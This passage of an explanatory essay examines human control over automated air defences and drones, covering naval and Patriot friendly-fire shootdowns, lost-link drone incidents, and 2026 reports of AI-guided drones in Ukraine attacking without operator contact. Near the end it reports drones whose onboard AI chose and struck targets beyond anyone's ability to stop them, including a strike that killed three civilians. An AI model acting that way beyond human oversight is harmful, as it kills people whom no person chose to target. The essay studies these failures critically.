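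The strike group's staff also had a chance to intervene. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how, at 11:25 p.m., the group's lawyer noticed the symbols for friendly aircraft on a track labelled as an enemy missile. Somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. But the battle watch captain, apparently the officer on duty for the group's commander, gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

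The public version of the investigation does not fully explain his silence, and the Navy redacted many of the conclusions. The staff were hearing about a possible mistake during those minutes, so they may still have been working out which aircraft the ship was shooting at. TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, which suggests that some warnings did not have the authority of an order.

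An immediate order to hold fire would probably not have saved the first jet, but it might have prevented the second missile, which followed about a minute after the first. The rest of the delay could have led to more deaths, because the Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet. The ship did not fire on that jet, but no order from the strike group had stopped it.

### The people who knew

None of the investigations found a case in which someone tried to stop a launch and the control failed. Rogers could have chosen not to turn his key, the Saratoga's launcher stayed inhibited until a crew member armed it, and the strike group had three orders for stopping the Gettysburg. In each case, the people with the right information did not hold the control or did not know they needed to use it.

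| Ship that fired | Who had the right information | Time left to stop a launch | Why no order to stop came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The captain of the Sides | Perhaps a minute | He assumed that the Vincennes knew more |
| Saratoga | The officers running the exercise | About ten minutes | They did not know that the crew was preparing a real shot |
| Gettysburg | The jets' crews, then the strike group's staff | Almost none for the first missile, about a minute for the second | The information spread, but nobody with authority acted on it in time |

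The authorisation controls in earlier systems would have done little here. Safeguard's coded switches and the Minuteman crews' authentication codes were meant to block launches that lacked proper authority, but Rogers and the captain of the Gettysburg both had it. Such codes can confirm who gave an order but not whether a track has been correctly identified as a fighter.

A faster hold-fire button would not have helped much on either ship. The Saratoga's officers had ten minutes and needed only to say "exercise", or to hear the missile operator's question for themselves. Speed did matter on the Gettysburg, but pressing a button took little time compared with noticing the error and telling somebody who could give the order.

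The Saratoga's court of inquiry called for standard phrases and a rule that operators repeat each order back. Repeating an order catches misheard words, but everybody heard "arm and tune" correctly. Repeating it would not have exposed the misunderstanding unless officers and operators also agreed on what it meant. The court therefore wanted the Navy to teach both groups the same terms.

### The case for automatic fire

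Human approval did not guarantee against any of these mistakes, and it may also take too long against fast missiles. Crowe justified sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf by citing the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile that Iran could launch from its coast on a few minutes' notice and whose flight time he put at "a matter of seconds". He was defending the choice of ship, not a firing mode, but such a short flight time would also leave little time for a person to approve firing.

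Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, would cover 66 km in that time. If it skimmed the waves and first appeared on radar 30 km away, it would hit the ship 100 seconds later. As with the invented battery, the crew would have less than those 100 seconds to approve a shot, and less still if several missiles arrived together.

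Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark, and afterwards the Navy reminded its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Rogers's crew had that attack in mind.

Official support for automatic modes comes with conditions. The US directive on autonomous weapons exempts ship defences from its special review only if operators supervise them and the attack is too fast or too large for ordinary responses. Crowe insisted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people still had to make that judgment. His account suggests limiting automatic fire to targets that behave like missiles.

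Under the invented doctrine statement at the start, the computer would not have fired on Flight 655, which the Vincennes's crew shot down. The plane was almost 13,000 feet up and flying at 385 knots, so it met neither the altitude condition nor the speed condition. The outcome is less clear for the Gettysburg's targets. A jet coming in to land on a carrier flies low, and with a broken friend-or-foe system it would have sent no usable reply, though the speed condition might have protected it. But the second crew accelerated to escape, which would have made their jet look more like a missile under the same rule.

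People authorised the shots in all three incidents, so the incidents are not direct evidence of how often a fully automatic mode would make mistakes. The US Army's Patriot batteries, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, are a better test. The requirement for operator supervision also looks weak in the raids that justify automatic fire, since an operator who has no time to approve each shot will rarely have time to veto one. The crew then exercises most of its control by writing the rule and choosing when to switch it on. The Vincennes's close-in gun was in automatic mode with its hold still on, so a person had to decide when to let it fire.

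## Patriot and the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, which the US Army has used since 1984, defends troops and bases against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch the screens. About 60 American and allied batteries took part in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The batteries also shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

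### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

Patriot's computer compares each object on the radar with stored criteria. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems (Bode and Watts, 2021), these include the object's flight path, point of origin and whether it keeps to the airspace rules. A missing friend-or-foe reply also counts against it. The computer then labels the object an aircraft, a ballistic missile, a cruise missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar signals) and shows the crew the matching symbol.

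The next step depends on the mode, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to fire | An operator must authorise it | The computer fires unless an operator stops it |
| If the operators do nothing | No launch | Launch, provided a launcher is ready |
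| After launch | An operator can abort the missile in flight | An operator can abort the missile in flight |

The launchers have a separate setting, "ready" or "standby". A launcher on standby cannot fire in either mode, so the setting works as a technical gate.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, whose computers dealt with warheads arriving from space, where there were no airliners or friendly fighters. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where both fly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to handle each step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley thinks the apparent success of that war made the Army complacent.

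### Weapons free, tight and hold

Commanders control how freely batteries may fire through three standing orders. In standard US usage they mean:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

Under "weapons free", a crew may shoot at an aircraft whose transponder has failed. Under "weapons tight", the crew needs some positive evidence that the aircraft is hostile, and the lack of a transponder reply should not be enough by itself. "Weapons hold" is easy to confuse with "hold fire", the order to stop an engagement already under way.

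The television reporter Robert Riggs was embedded with a Patriot battalion in 2003. In *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), he reports that the batteries were on "weapons free", which he defines as permission for a battalion to launch without higher approval. The standard definition instead concerns how sure the crew must be of its target.

The order probably mattered less than it seems in either shootdown. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, only against ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, against anti-radiation missiles. Both crews believed they were shooting at a missile. The first crew could have fired even under "weapons hold", because it thought it was defending itself.

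### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings.

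The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent a friend-or-foe query, got no reply, and fired. Bode and Watts cite an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision. The Ministry of Defence does not specify the battery's mode, but it describes the crew as deciding and launching, so a person probably authorised this shot.

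The wrong symbol came from criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending towards its base could fit them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Bode and Watts point out that a narrower profile may miss a real missile that flies a little slower or at a different angle, but with one known enemy this was probably an acceptable risk.

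A friend-or-foe reply would have prevented the misclassification. Technicians had checked the Tornado's equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, yet the Board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew could not follow the procedure for aircraft returning without a working transponder unless they knew theirs had failed.

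The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor. But the missing codes mattered only if part of the Tornado's transponder still worked, because if the whole transponder had lost power, it would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The battery may have lacked those codes because it was poorly connected. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that a battery is working apart from its headquarters. The Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

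The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. But the crew did not know that, and if they had waited and the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed their radar and perhaps killed them.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British commander who reviewed the Board's report asked for a friend-or-foe check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning of any kind of transponder failure.

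### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. Hawley says they apparently wanted a second look before the system could fire.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The accounts of Hawley, Riggs and Central Command, whose findings appear in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), give roughly this sequence:

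1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which also classed the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later another battery, Echo, picked it up closer to the front. Echo's computer predicted that the missile would land on Echo itself.
3. Each report made the others more convincing, and the operators became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same missile.
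4. The tactical director at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. With a launcher ready and the system still in automatic mode, two missiles left.
6. The pilot of one jet, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw two flashes and tried to evade. The missiles hit in less than ten seconds.

Hawley calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage", although the director had only wanted to prepare. The Washington Post reported that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". It adds that somebody broke the proper procedures for obtaining that status, but doesn't explain how. Riggs's unnamed sources likewise describe an order to prepare the launchers that led to an automated launch.

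So the order amounted to permission to fire, whatever the director meant by it. In automatic mode, the computer was already authorised to engage ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting prevented it from doing so. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. As with "arm and tune" on the Saratoga, the people or equipment at the launcher acted on the order in a way the speaker did not expect.

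Echo's crew could in principle still have stopped the launch. Pressing one button would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources say the missiles launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles (160 km) to the south, Alpha battery's crew then saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 change from "unknown" to "missile". They had more time, examined the flight data and did not fire, despite an order to launch.

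An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of judging in hindsight. He seems right, since the director would have had only seconds to discover the mistake and act. Central Command's spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The accounts also disagree about what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile. The interceptor flew to the predicted place, switched on its seeker and found White's jet. Riggs reports that the command post's screen showed a missile and, separately, an unidentified object, which fits Hawley's version better. If Hawley is right, a friendly reply from White's transponder might not have cleared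 the false track. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody can reconstruct the engagement accurately.

### Thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile

The Defense Science Board's task force identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, a ratio the task force rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

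This ratio makes even a very accurate computer hard to trust. If it recognised all nine missiles but labelled 1 in 1,000 friendly flights a missile, it would produce 41 false alarms, and only 9 of its 50 missile symbols, or 18%, would be real. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about four false alarms, and roughly two-thirds of the symbols would be real. In a heavy attack with 500 missiles and the same number of friendly flights, more than 90% of even the less accurate computer's missile symbols would be real. Whether it is safe to tell operators to trust the symbol therefore depends on the ratio of missiles to friendly flights.

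Riggs reports that the war produced hundreds of false missile tracks. Before the invasion, he saw soldiers in a command post studying a missile symbol when an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly fired at a Navy jet. A battery in Jordan had already seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

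The task force wanted a more reliable identification system, protected corridors for returning aircraft, and more control for Patriot's operators. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, acted faster. After the second shootdown, it withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required them to get its permission for each engagement.

This revocation dealt with the danger to friendly aircraft, but Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more missiles came, so the arrangement went untested. The Air Force still held engagement authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

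### Why people supervise automation badly

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of work. Watching for a rare failure is tiring, and each day the computer is right gives the operator less reason to check it. When something goes wrong, an operator who has only been watching notices it late and needs time to work out what is happening. An operator who rarely controls an engagement also loses the skill to do so.

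Automation can also make the job harder by adding components that somebody has to monitor, and an operator who wants to overrule the computer must understand how it reached its conclusion. In Patriot's automatic mode, crews had few points at which they could influence the computer's decision process short of stopping it. According to Hawley, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

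Hawley blames the Army for making this worse by reducing its crews' training and experience after 1991. Courses concentrated on rote drills that would get soldiers certified quickly, and taught them to trust the system without question. He would instead give crews difficult cases, including some in which the computer is wrong, so that they learn when to trust it. He would also keep operators in their jobs longer, because the Army tends to move them on before they become proficient.

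The Army later accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its courses, and taught crews how to query a classification. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

Hawley doubts that training can solve the problem completely. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job, partly because simulators are poor at reproducing the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene. Riggs saw an example in Kuwait, where Raytheon's trainer could not get Patriot to reproduce the false tracks for practice. Hawley still accepts automatic fire against large missile attacks, in which a crew that trusted the computer too little could be overwhelmed. He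 also wants designers to test systems with expert operators early, while they can still change the design.

A weakness of Hawley's argument is that it is partly a story of his own vindication. He had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". A warning that people will trust machines too much would fit many accidents, and Hawley concedes that his field cannot predict when they will happen or how many there will be. But he had worked on Patriot and had opposed a particular way of using it, so his warning is more impressive than a general one.

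### Faulty tracks or trusting crews?

Another explanation is that Patriot's crews acted reasonably on wrong information from their equipment. One way to compare the explanations is to ask how different changes would have affected each case.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| A working transponder | Would have prevented the misclassification | Perhaps nothing, if the track was false |
| Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Would probably have prevented it | Nothing, because the computer reported a ballistic missile |
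| Crews trained to doubt the symbol | Uncertain, because an isolated crew had little to check it against | Uncertain, because Echo had only seconds |
| A tactical director who remembered the automatic mode | Nothing | Would probably have prevented or delayed the launch |

Faulty classification and identification look like the main causes of the Tornado shootdown. Even a sceptical crew would have seen an apparent missile with no transponder reply and had one minute to decide. Waiting might have saved the aircraft, but the crew had no way to know that it was safe to wait.

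Hawley's explanation is stronger for the F/A-18. A false track started the sequence, but the Army already knew about false tracks, and commanders had installed a safeguard after the Tornado shootdown. The safeguard failed because its operator misunderstood what the system would do. Better classification would have removed this particular danger, while better training would also have helped with errors nobody had yet discovered.

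The two explanations are also connected. Bode and Watts note that the Army kept promising that a technical fix was close. It could instead have treated the weak identification system and the false tracks as reasons to teach crews caution. Over-reliance on automation was therefore partly official policy, and it would be unfair to blame it on lazy or inattentive soldiers.

### Bode and Watts on other air defences

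Bode and Watts catalogue automated features in 28 air-defence systems and examine four that shot down the wrong aircraft. They conclude that operators often formally keep the final decision but lack the knowledge, information and time to make it properly, and call such control "meaningless". Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. The tactical director's order shows that this requirement may guarantee little. He deliberately gave an order, and a launch followed, but he had not decided to fire.

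Bode and Watts's other cases are weaker evidence of over-reliance on automation than the Patriot ones. The crew of the Vincennes ignored correct data from their computer. In July 2014 a Russian-made Buk launcher shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, but it is not known how much its crew relied on automation. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176. Iran said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to meet the system's automatic criteria.

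The crews' isolation is a more consistent pattern. The Buk launcher was apparently operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. The Iranian crew had been warned of incoming cruise missiles, had about ten seconds to act, and could not get their request for permission through to their superiors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked its normal links. This pattern supports the Defense Science Board's emphasis on shared information at least as much as it supports Hawley's emphasis on vigilance.

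Bode and Watts chose cases that had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often supervision fails. The catalogue shows that automatic features are widespread but gives no accident rate. Their conclusion fits Echo on the night it shot down White, when the crew had only seconds and three sources seemed to confirm the same mistake. It fits Alpha poorly, because that crew used its extra time to find the error.

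It also does not fit Echo's behaviour well on the following day. According to Riggs's sources, the battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the symbols and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If even one had been a missile with a chemical warhead, which intelligence briefings had led the battalion to expect, holding fire could have killed many of the soldiers Echo was there to protect.

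## Drones and missiles that lose contact with their controllers

When Echo battery lost contact with its command post, its officers could still distrust their screens and hold fire. A drone or guided missile has nobody aboard to do that, so if its controller's signals stop, it can only follow instructions people gave it beforehand. These are usually to destroy itself, return to base, circle or carry on.

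| Response | What happens to the last order | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy itself | It ends | A brief fault or some jamming costs the craft, and the debris has to land somewhere |
| Return to base | An order to come home replaces it | The craft needs working navigation, and an enemy can end its mission by jamming |
| Circle | It waits until the signal comes back | The fuel may run out first |
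| Carry on | It stays in force | Nobody can cancel it |

Designers decide which of these a craft can do. The unit that flies it may be able to choose among them and set a route home, but only before it loses contact. The craft and its weapons can also follow different rules. For example, a drone might continue along its planned route but be unable to release a missile until an operator regains contact.

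A drone or missile that continues its mission after losing contact resembles the hypothetical battery that stays armed until a stop order arrives. Even this design is more cautious than Perimeter, in which lost contact helped to give people new authority.

### The Snark of December 1956

On early missile test ranges, a safety officer could send a radio signal that destroyed a missile in flight. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Thor Missile Destroyed*, an American Thor missile turned off course soon after its launch from Florida in August 1957. It seemed to be making a wide sweep that could have brought it back towards the mainland, so the testers had to destroy it.

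This method had failed eight months earlier with the Snark, a pilotless jet that Northrop built to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. *The Day They Lost the Snark* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) reports that one took off from Cape Canaveral on 5 December 1956 to fly to the area around Puerto Rico and back. It drifted eight miles to the right for every 100 it flew and did not respond to commands to correct its course.

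When the missile reached the Bahamas, the range safety officer on Mayaguana Island received orders to end the flight. His destruct signals had no effect, and neither did commands from stations further along the range. Staff at the last station, on St Lucia, later told a visitor that four of them had filed past the safety console in a kind of conga line, each trying the destruct signals. Fighters from Puerto Rico took off too late to catch the missile. It was last seen off Venezuela, heading for the Amazon.

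The Air Force concluded that the voltage in the missile's power supply had dropped too low to switch the destruct system to its emergency battery. The battery was there in case the main power failed, but connecting it required some of that power. The engine kept running, so the missile flew on without a working destruct system. Later Snarks had a second power circuit.

The missile probably also carried an hour's spare fuel, enough for about 550 miles. Test planners routinely added this to allow for wind, or to check that a Snark was responding to commands before it landed. On this flight, the reserve only let the uncontrolled missile fly further.

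*SM-62 Snark*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, states that a farmer found the missile in the Brazilian rainforest in 1983, but Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that nobody seems to know for sure where it came down. The magazine mentions the report of the farmer's find and another that puts the find in the state of Maranhão, about 2,800 miles from Cape Canaveral. It estimates that the missile could have flown only about 2,450 miles.

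### Destruction on command or on silence

A missile can instead destroy itself whenever its guidance signals stop. The US Army's Nike anti-aircraft missiles may have worked this way, but this is unconfirmed. BOMARC also had an automatic self-destruct mechanism, but it was triggered by low altitude rather than by loss of signal.

Destroying a missile by command requires its receiver to work when something else has already gone wrong. If the missile instead destroys itself when it stops receiving a signal, a failed receiver ends the flight. Even that design might not have stopped the Snark, because an automatic charge also needs power. It would have needed a battery connected from the start, and such a battery can set off the charge by accident.

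A rule that the Snark destroy itself on losing contact would also have made it nearly useless in a war. Northrop was developing it to carry a warhead up to 5,500 nautical miles (about 10,200 km), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter II, Section 3*. Most of that flight would have been far beyond any American ground station, and the enemy could have brought the missile down by jamming its radio link. The rule is much better suited to a missile defending a city, which stays close to its guidance radar and may fall on the people it is defending.

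### A Reaper heading for the border

Armed forces usually want their drones back, so a drone that loses its link commonly flies home. The Register (2010) says such losses of contact are routine and seldom have serious consequences.

The US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009, according to its official account, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote northern area. It hit a mountainside, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries.

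Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* adds details from a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. After repeated attempts to regain control of the drone, an F-15E fighter took off from Bagram Airfield to stop it before it entered Tajikistan. The fighter's missile knocked out the drone's engine. The controller then regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into the mountain. If this is right, the two overrides worked together, since the fighter ended the flight and the controller chose where the drone crashed.

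None of these accounts explains why the Reaper kept going. Its lost-link routine may have failed to start, or followed a bad route, or been damaged by whatever broke the connection. Harwood reports in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that an Air Force spokesman refused to speculate about the cause. The Air Force promised to convene a board of investigation, but any report the board published is hard to find.

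Shooting down a runaway drone works only if a fighter can reach it in time. According to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009), the Reaper cruises at about 300 km/h, which made it much easier to catch than a Snark flying three times as fast.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a pilotless helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter's program was supposed to bring it back to base, but it veered northwest.

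The unmanned Navy helicopter flew 23 miles (37 km) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman told CBS News (*Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*) that it was still about 40 miles from the city. The Navy told the aviation authorities that the aircraft was its own. According to IEEE Spectrum, which cites The New York Times, the operators took about half an hour to regain control, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter. The operators restored the link by moving to another ground control station and landed the helicopter at a nearby airfield.

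AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman confirming that the return program "did not happen as planned". A rear admiral blamed a "software logic flaw", The Register reports. The Navy has not explained the flaw further, so it is unclear whether the program never started or started and gave the wrong course. The Navy changed its operating procedures and installed new software, and the Fire Scout flew again on 10 October, according to FlightGlobal.

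The second control station mattered because the routine aboard the aircraft had failed, and the fault that cut the first link did not affect the spare one. The Snark also had several spare transmitters at its ground stations, but they all relied on the same dead circuit in the missile.

A later Fire Scout flight shows how much easier it is to handle a failing aircraft when the link works. On a mission from the frigate USS Simpson, the helicopter could not lock on to the system that guides it down to the deck. NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* reports that the operators made several approaches, moved it a safe distance from the ship, and ditched it in the sea. The ship's crew recovered it that night.

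### Predators that never came back

Official reports describe several accidents in which the Predator, a smaller armed drone that the Air Force flew before the Reaper, lost contact with its controllers. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) covers a Predator that lost contact in April 2009 while carrying a Hellfire missile and crashed instead of returning to its base. Another lost contact that May, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) records that nobody had found a crash site four months later.

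In the May case the Air Force specified that the aircraft had lost its "return link", which carries data from the drone to the ground. A Predator with a Hellfire missile lost the same link in July 2011, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation MQ-1B T/N 06-3174, Jalabad, Afghanistan*. A crew that loses only this link can no longer see what the drone is doing, but the drone may still be receiving signals from the ground. If it is, a routine triggered by the loss of incoming signals would not start.

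The clearest explanation comes from a drone crash in June 2015. U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that leaking fuel had caught fire and damaged the electrical system, data link and flight controls. The fire cut the drone off from its crew and prevented it from flying its emergency lost-link route. The Minuteman and Perimeter examples involved similar shared faults.

Crews lost control of two more Predators within two weeks of each other in 2017. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation MQ-1B, T/N 02-3100* says that the crew in August permanently lost the ability to monitor and control the aircraft. Air Force investigators could not establish why the link failed in the September case, and nobody had found the wreckage by the end of their investigation.

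These reports were written because the aircraft were lost. A drone that loses contact for two minutes and then flies home does not get an accident report, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often lost-link routines fail. They do suggest that a drone that fails to return usually crashes, and that the Reaper and the Fire Scout were unusual in flying for so long as if under control.

### A timer of 30 seconds or ten minutes

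Links often drop for a moment, so a designer may want a drone to wait before it turns back. Suppose a craft is at the edge of its permitted area and flying straight out when the signal stops. It turns round only when a timer runs out. The table gives the distance it flies beyond the edge, using the Reaper's cruising speed and the 600 miles per hour (966 km/h) that Northrop originally planned for the Snark.

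| Timer | Reaper | Snark |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.5 km | 8 km |
| 10 minutes | 50 km | 161 km |

With the longer timer, the Reaper would spend about 20 minutes outside its area, including the flight back. Its crew could avoid this by keeping it at least 50 km inside the edge, but then it could not work in a wide strip along a border.

The difference is larger if the craft may also attack while the timer runs. A drone that can fly in any direction for 30 seconds at 300 km/h can reach any point in an area of about 20 square kilometres. In ten minutes it can reach any point in almost 7,900 square kilometres. Making the timer 20 times as long therefore makes the area in which the drone might find something to attack 400 times as large.

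A short timer has drawbacks too. If the link drops for a minute at a time, a drone with a 30-second timer will turn for home at every interruption, while one with a ten-minute timer will carry on. Thirty seconds of jamming would also be enough to turn back the drone with the shorter timer.

Designers can avoid part of this trade-off by giving the drone a map of its permitted area and programming it to turn at the edge, however long the signal has been gone. This technical gate would need no link, but it would depend on the drone's ability to determine its position. Neither a timer nor a map would have helped the Fire Scout if the software that was supposed to turn it round was faulty.

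### Finishing an attack without a link

In Ukraine both sides jam drones so heavily that a drone that returned home whenever it lost contact would rarely hit anything. One solution, described by an analyst from a drone regiment in 24 Канал's Ukrainian news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), is for the operator to lock the drone on to a target, so that it can complete the attack even if Russian jamming then cuts the link.

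When a drone or missile loses contact with its controller, the last order stays in force, but it covers only one target that a person has chosen, and usually for a short time. If the link is down when the operator realises during the final approach that the target is an ambulance, the operator cannot withdraw the order. The drone still has no permission to look for another target. The US directive on autonomous weapons sets the same limit for lost communications.

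Two reports published in the summer of 2026 describe drones that went past this line.

### The "Terminator" test

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time, in a Ukrainian test about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center and spoke at an event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London. OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026) relays his account:

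1. A unit launched ten drones towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.
2. After three to five kilometres, the drones switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for people, buildings and vehicles and attacked them.
3. The unit had no contact with the drones and received nothing back from them.
4. People then flew other drones over the area and found several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck.

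Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test. *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian news report, states that the drones did not come from his company and that the test was a one-off. No footage shows the attacks. The Ukrainian defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test, and officials at the London event said that Ukraine forbids using AI for the final decision to strike.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the claim as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy is well placed to have heard about such a test, and he gave details that others could check. But the claim that these ten drones killed anyone is inferred from bodies found afterwards, on a front where ordinary drones were also killing soldiers. *Potrjeno* reports that the deaths looked much like those caused by ordinary drones, so either kind of drone could have caused them.

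If the account is true, the drones acted within their tasking. Kokhanovskyy said that the unit knew everything in the area would be dead. This was a very broad standing authorisation, whose only important limits were the place and the drones' battery life. A medic, a surrendering soldier or a lost Ukrainian patrol in the same area would apparently have met the conditions for attack too. The CAPTOR mine also worked without a link, but it ignored surface ships.

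### The Molniya without an antenna

On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Russian Molniya attack drone with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. UNIAN's *Плохой знак* quotes him calling this a "bad sign". Five days later, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians.

The New York Times reported in August that one of these drones had been fully autonomous. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, gives the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Ukrainian investigators said it had no antenna for an operator's commands and contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. They found terrain images for navigation in its unencrypted memory, along with code listing the kinds of object it was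 trained to attack.

People had still chosen the general target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators directed the drone to the petrol station, and its software was meant to find a propane tank there. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded close by.

The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could steer or stop the drone after launch. It doesn't show that a computer chose the target, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The evidence that a computer chose the target is mostly the code, which Ukrainian experts have described but outsiders have not examined. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed parts were its product, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone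 that killed the three people. All the investigators work for or with one side in the war.

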